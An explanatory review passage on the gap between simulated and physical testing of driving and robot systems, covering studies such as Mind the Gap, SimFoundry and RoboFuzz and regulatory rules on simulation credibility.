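*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared the Donkey model car with the simulator that later served as its twin in the digital-siblings study. The researchers used a photograph to rebuild the real track, which was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, in the simulator. They also matched the camera settings and frame rate, and limited both cars to 1.4 metres per second.

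The comparison used the lane-keeping networks DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each network was trained separately in each environment, on 30 laps of human driving there. Because both the learned policy and the environment change, the results cannot separate their effects.

In normal conditions, every network completed 50 laps without leaving the road. The steering angles matched, but the cars' positions on the road differed significantly, which a tester who compared only steering angles would have missed. The real car drove less smoothly and corrected its course more sharply. Possible causes are noisier images and the delay before the real wheels respond, which the simulator lacks.

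The researchers then disturbed the camera images with 19 effects, such as fog, blur and changes in brightness, at five strengths. This gave 285 tests across the three networks, each run once in simulation and once on the real car. In 58% of the tests the outcome was equally severe, meaning the car failed in neither environment or had the same kind of failure in the same fifth of the track in both. The outcome was worse on the real car in 27% of tests and worse in simulation in 15%.

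Pass and fail verdicts agreed more often, in about 85% of the tests. The paper reports the first row of the next table directly. The second row is calculated from the paper's totals and may be off by one or two runs.

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 61 | 25 |
| Fails in simulation | about 18 | about 181 |

About 91% of the simulated failures recurred on the real car, but 29% of the simulated passes became failures there, so a simulated pass was less reliable than a simulated failure.

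Cohen's kappa is about 0.63, far above the values for the simulator pairs in the SimFusion experiments. But the strongest effects leave little of the scene visible in either environment, which makes agreement more likely. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since nobody repeated the tests.

Simulation results transferred to the real car better for some kinds of test than for others. When the researchers changed contrast, brightness or colour saturation, the networks passed 18 of 45 tests in simulation but 7 on the real car. When they reduced image quality, for example by compressing the images, the networks passed 30 of 45 in simulation and 35 on the real car.

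Deliberate attacks worked better in simulation than on the real car. The researchers added a fixed pattern to the camera images, calculated to push the steering to one side. Chauffeur failed 8 of 12 such tests in simulation and none on the real car. No attack had a worse outcome on the real car than in simulation.

Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated passes to repeat on the track. They ran each network many times on the same image, with random parts switched off each time, and used the spread of the steering angles to measure uncertainty. Repeating only the more uncertain half of the 86 passes would have exposed 21 of the 25 hidden failures and saved 44 physical tests. At the paper's figure of five minutes per test, that is less than four hours, although the paper reports a saving of about 13 hours.

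### What realistic images can and cannot fix

If most of the differences came from how the images look, translating images between the two environments should remove those differences. Stocco and colleagues used CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to make images from one source look like images from another. The real car could not measure its position on the track, so in the 2021 study they trained a second network to estimate it from camera images. The training images came from the simulator, which provides the car's exact position, and CycleGAN made them look like photographs. On real photographs, the estimates were off by 2.3 centimetres on average, or 4% of the road's width. The translated images were therefore realistic enough to train a network that worked in the real world.

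In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) recorded 31 real drives, converted the 7,906 photographs into simulator-style images, and compared the steering errors of two networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, on both versions. When the networks were trained on real photographs, the errors showed no statistically significant difference on 17 of the 31 drives for Autumn and 24 for Chauffeur.

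An earlier study had paired real recordings with simulated scenes that led a network to steer similarly, even if the scenes looked different. When Stocco and colleagues analysed 31 of these pairs, the corresponding numbers were 1 and 7. Results were mixed on a cruder measure, the share of drives on which the average errors differed by less than 2.5 degrees. With translation, this share was higher for Chauffeur (90% compared with 84%) but much lower for Autumn (39% compared with 74%).

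The networks did not drive in this part of the study. A translated photograph also keeps the real road's shape and the real car's position, so it cannot reveal an error in the simulated physics. The 2021 study had already found similar steering angles but different paths, which suggests that more realistic images would remove only part of the gap.

### Correct rankings with wrong success rates

Robot developers often need to know which of several policies is best, and they can find out from a simulator even if its success rates are wrong. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds a simulated copy of a scene from one video. The system separates the objects, generates a 3D model of each, and uses a vision-language model to estimate properties such as mass and friction.

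The researchers tested up to five policies on seven tasks, both on a real robot arm and in the simulated copies, usually with 25 runs per policy and task. They also rebuilt the scenes with an earlier system, PolaRiS. Each cell in the table lists success rates in per cent for π0, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, in that order. The last four rows add GR00T N1.7 and DreamZero.

| Task | Real robot | SimFoundry | PolaRiS |
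|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishes | 100, 100, 40 | 34, 64, 0 | 0, 8, 0 |
| Put a marker in a drawer | 48, 60, 32 | 4, 20, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Throw a cup in a bin | 20, 48, 0 | 0, 4, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Put fruit on a plate | 0, 72, 4, 40, 8 | 4, 80, 20, 32, 12 | 4, 28, 24, 4, 4 |
| Put a cup in a bowl | 88, 100, 68, 92, 100 | 56, 92, 40, 92, 92 | 20, 36, 76, 48, 68 |
| Put a marker in a cup | 40, 92, 28, 88, 88 | 40, 88, 28, 88, 80 | 0, 4, 4, 12, 4 |
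| Clear the table | 0, 40, 0, 8, 16 | 12, 36, 0, 28, 28 | 0, 0, 4, 0, 12 |

In the drawer task, the three policies ranked in the same order in SimFoundry as on the real robot, but their success rates were 20%, 4% and 0% in simulation and 60%, 48% and 32% on the robot. Across the first three tasks, the average success rate was 14% in SimFoundry and 50% on the robot. SimFoundry was much more accurate on the other four tasks, which were simpler. Their average success rate was 47% in simulation and 49% on the robot, and the typical error for a single policy was 9 percentage points.

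Ranawaka and colleagues summarise the match with two measures that largely ignore such errors. The first is the correlation between real and simulated success rates, which averaged 0.911 over the seven tasks. The second is the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy i, it takes the largest real difference from any policy j that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to i, and averages these over the N policies:

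MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|, counting only wrongly ordered pairs.

Here x is the real success rate. A rank violation of 0 means that the simulator made no ranking error that matters, and SimFoundry averaged 0.018. But a simulator that reported a tenth of every real success rate would still get a perfect 1 for correlation and 0 for rank violation, so neither measure can support a claim such as "this robot succeeds 90% of the time".

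The rankings are less certain than these scores suggest. With only three policies, a random order is correct one time in six, and unrelated success rates reach a correlation of 0.9 about one time in seven. The ranking on the real robot is also uncertain. In the drawer task, the best policy succeeded 15 times in 25 and the worst 8 times, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The four tasks with five policies are stronger evidence.

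Part of the error in the drawer task came from its first step, opening the drawer. When the simulated runs started with the drawer already open, the success rates rose to 52%, 76% and 36%, close to the real rates for the whole task. This suggests that opening the drawer was much harder in simulation than in reality. The match does not show that the rest of the simulation is accurate, because the real robot still had to open the drawer.

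### When the ranking fails too

All the policies in the table learned from real robot data. When Ranawaka and colleagues trained π0.5 on simulated demonstrations instead, SimFoundry no longer ranked the versions correctly.

| Task | π0.5 trained for the task on | Success in SimFoundry | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a marker in a drawer | Simulated data | 60% | 20% |
| Put a marker in a drawer | Real data | 20% | 60% |
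| Put a marker in a drawer | Both | 60% | 92% |
| Throw a cup in a bin | Simulated data | 48% | 20% |
| Throw a cup in a bin | Real data | 4% | 48% |
| Throw a cup in a bin | Both | 60% | 96% |

A developer choosing between the first two versions by simulated score would have picked the worse one for both tasks. Each version did better in the environment where it was trained, much as the humanoid policies did when researchers swapped physics engines. The researchers also used simulated scores to decide which stage of training to keep, and this may have raised those scores further.

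The most extreme result came from a two-armed robot. A policy trained only on the exact copy of the scene put the cup in the bin in 97% of simulated runs but never on the real robot. After training with nine additional variants of the objects, its success rate rose to 28% on the real robot and stayed at 97% in simulation.

Simulators can therefore be useful for ranking policies with similar training. The repaired physics engine described earlier also brought the simulated ranking of five policies close to their real ranking. Using simulators to compare policies trained in different environments is riskier.

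### Two simulators and one robot

The SimFoundry researchers ran the same policies in SimFoundry, in PolaRiS and on the robot, so their results can also be used to test directly whether agreement between simulators predicts the real result. In nine of the 29 combinations of policy and task, the two simulated success rates differed by no more than 4 percentage points, or one run in 25. If agreement were a sign of accuracy, SimFoundry's success rates should be closer to the robot's in these nine than in the other 20.

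SimFoundry's average error was larger where the two simulators agreed (22 points) than where they did not (15 points). In five of the nine cases, the success rate was 4% or less in both simulators, while the real robot succeeded in 20% to 48% of its runs.

The sample is small and comes from one laboratory, and the two simulators are not independent. PolaRiS used SimFoundry's object models, and both systems probably used the same physics engine, since PolaRiS runs in Isaac Sim and SimFoundry exports its scenes to Isaac Lab, which is built on Isaac Sim. PolaRiS also works better when policies first train briefly on its simulated images, but the researchers skipped this step for both simulators. Most of the agreement came from hard tasks on which nearly every simulated run failed. The result shows that two simulators can agree closely while both are far from the real machine's results, but it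 does not show that agreement is generally misleading.

### Using the difference as a test oracle

Kim and Kim (2022), in *RoboFuzz*, treat a large difference between a simulated and a physical robot as an error in its own right. Their tool tests robots that use ROS, in which separate programs exchange messages. It works in a loop:

1. It finds out which programs exchange which messages.
2. It alters a message, for example a movement command.
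3. It sends the same message to the simulated robot and to the physical one, and records how both respond.
4. It checks the responses against a set of rules and reports an error if one is broken.
5. If there is no error, it scores how unusual the behaviour was, and keeps messages with rising scores as starting points for new ones.

One group of rules comes from physics. For example, if a robot reports that its position has changed, its speed cannot have been zero throughout. A second group comes from the robot's specification, such as its joint limits. The third group compares the two robots and reports an error if their behaviour is "sufficiently different".

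The tester has to decide how large a difference counts as disagreement. Satellite positioning readings vary slightly even when the robot stands still, and a real motor doesn't stop at exactly the same point every time. The threshold has to be above this noise, which testers can measure by repeating a test on the physical robot.

Kim and Kim found 30 new bugs in ROS and in four systems that use it, including the PX4 flight controller. Developers had acknowledged 25 and fixed six when the paper appeared. These totals cover all three groups of rules, and 13 of the bugs were in the internal layers of ROS, so not all 30 are differences between simulation and reality.

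The comparison also does not show what caused a difference. If a simulated drone climbs faster than the real one, the simulator may overstate the thrust, or the real drone may have a worn motor. Like other comparisons, this one misses errors that both robots share. The first two groups of rules, which do not need a second robot, can catch some of these errors.

### What the field measures

Few studies measure enough to show whether test verdicts transfer to reality. Lambertenghi and colleagues examined 235 studies of the reality gap in automated driving, selected from 4,195 publications. About 76% of the studies try to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic, and 94% report some kind of measurement or validation.

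The measurements fall into four families: how well the sensor data match, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and whether the outcome is safe. Only 61 studies (26%) report measurements from more than one family. For example, a study may show that its simulated camera images look more like photographs without checking whether the car brakes at the same moment.

Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that reducing a discrepancy does not by itself show that simulated and physical tests give the same verdict. Even the 61 broader studies do not establish which discrepancies change a verdict. For example, improving the simulated rain might double an image comparison score without changing any verdict if the driving system relies mainly on its laser scanner. A small error in braking distance might not be noticeable in the images but could turn many passes into failures.

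The label "real" can also mislead, because many experiments combine real and simulated parts. A real control computer can process simulated images, and a real car can drive among virtual vehicles. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore classify six parts of each experiment separately: the scenario, the other road users, perception, localisation (estimating the vehicle's position), the vehicle's actuators, and the control computer with its software. A test with a real car and virtual pedestrians can check the brakes, but not whether the camera detects a real pedestrian. A test with a small model car is physical but does not show how a full-size car will behave.

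Companies already combine environments for this reason. Besides simulations and hardware tests, the practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed use test tracks and public roads. Simulation makes faults easier to isolate, test tracks add real sensors and vehicles under controlled conditions, and public roads add situations that nobody thought to simulate. Developers do not always use them in this order, and often return to simulation after changing the software.

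The interviewees regarded these environments as complementary sources of evidence rather than substitutes. They also explained that physical evidence is scarce because engineers may have to fit extra cameras, positioning equipment and devices that read the vehicle's internal signals before a road test. The study covers only nine people, most of whom the researchers already knew, so it cannot show how common these practices are.

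### What regulators ask of a simulation

Regulators accept simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show that it is credible. A UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, which EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, publishes, has an annex on this subject. The UN framework asks about five properties:

| Property | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it |
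| Accuracy | How well it reproduces measured data |
| Correctness | Whether its data and algorithms are sound |
| Usability | Whether trained people use it under a controlled process |
| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits the system and driving conditions under assessment |

The EU's own approval rules for automated driving systems, available on EUR-Lex, also set criteria for simulated results. The JRC, the European Commission's research service, provides technical guidance for the assessment.

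The framework does not require a second simulator. Manufacturers may use several. Agreement between them could support the claim that each one calculates correctly, but it could not replace the comparison with measured data, which establishes accuracy.

New UN rules for automated driving are close to taking effect. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations approved them in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They consist of two texts, because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others let manufacturers certify their own. The text for countries with approval systems is UN Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

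The new rules contain few fixed tests. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after sale and a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe), according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. The second text, a global technical regulation, requires virtual, track and real-world testing, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). An amendment proposed in June 2026, also listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain (the simulator with its models and supporting software). This wording allows for several simulators, but the summaries include no requirement that they agree.

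It is still unclear how far simulation may replace the physical tests in other vehicle regulations. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN workshop on this question left several points open, including levels of credibility, uncertainties and safety margins. Participants proposed another workshop for January.

Euro NCAP (2025), which rates the safety of new cars, uses a procedure much like differential testing. The manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own physical tests, then uses the simulation to predict the car's result in each cell of a grid of test conditions. Euro NCAP tests the real car in randomly chosen cells. The manufacturer does not know these cells in advance, so it cannot tune the simulation to match only those. If the predictions were wrong in 10% of the cells, ten random physical tests would expose at least one error about 65% of the time.
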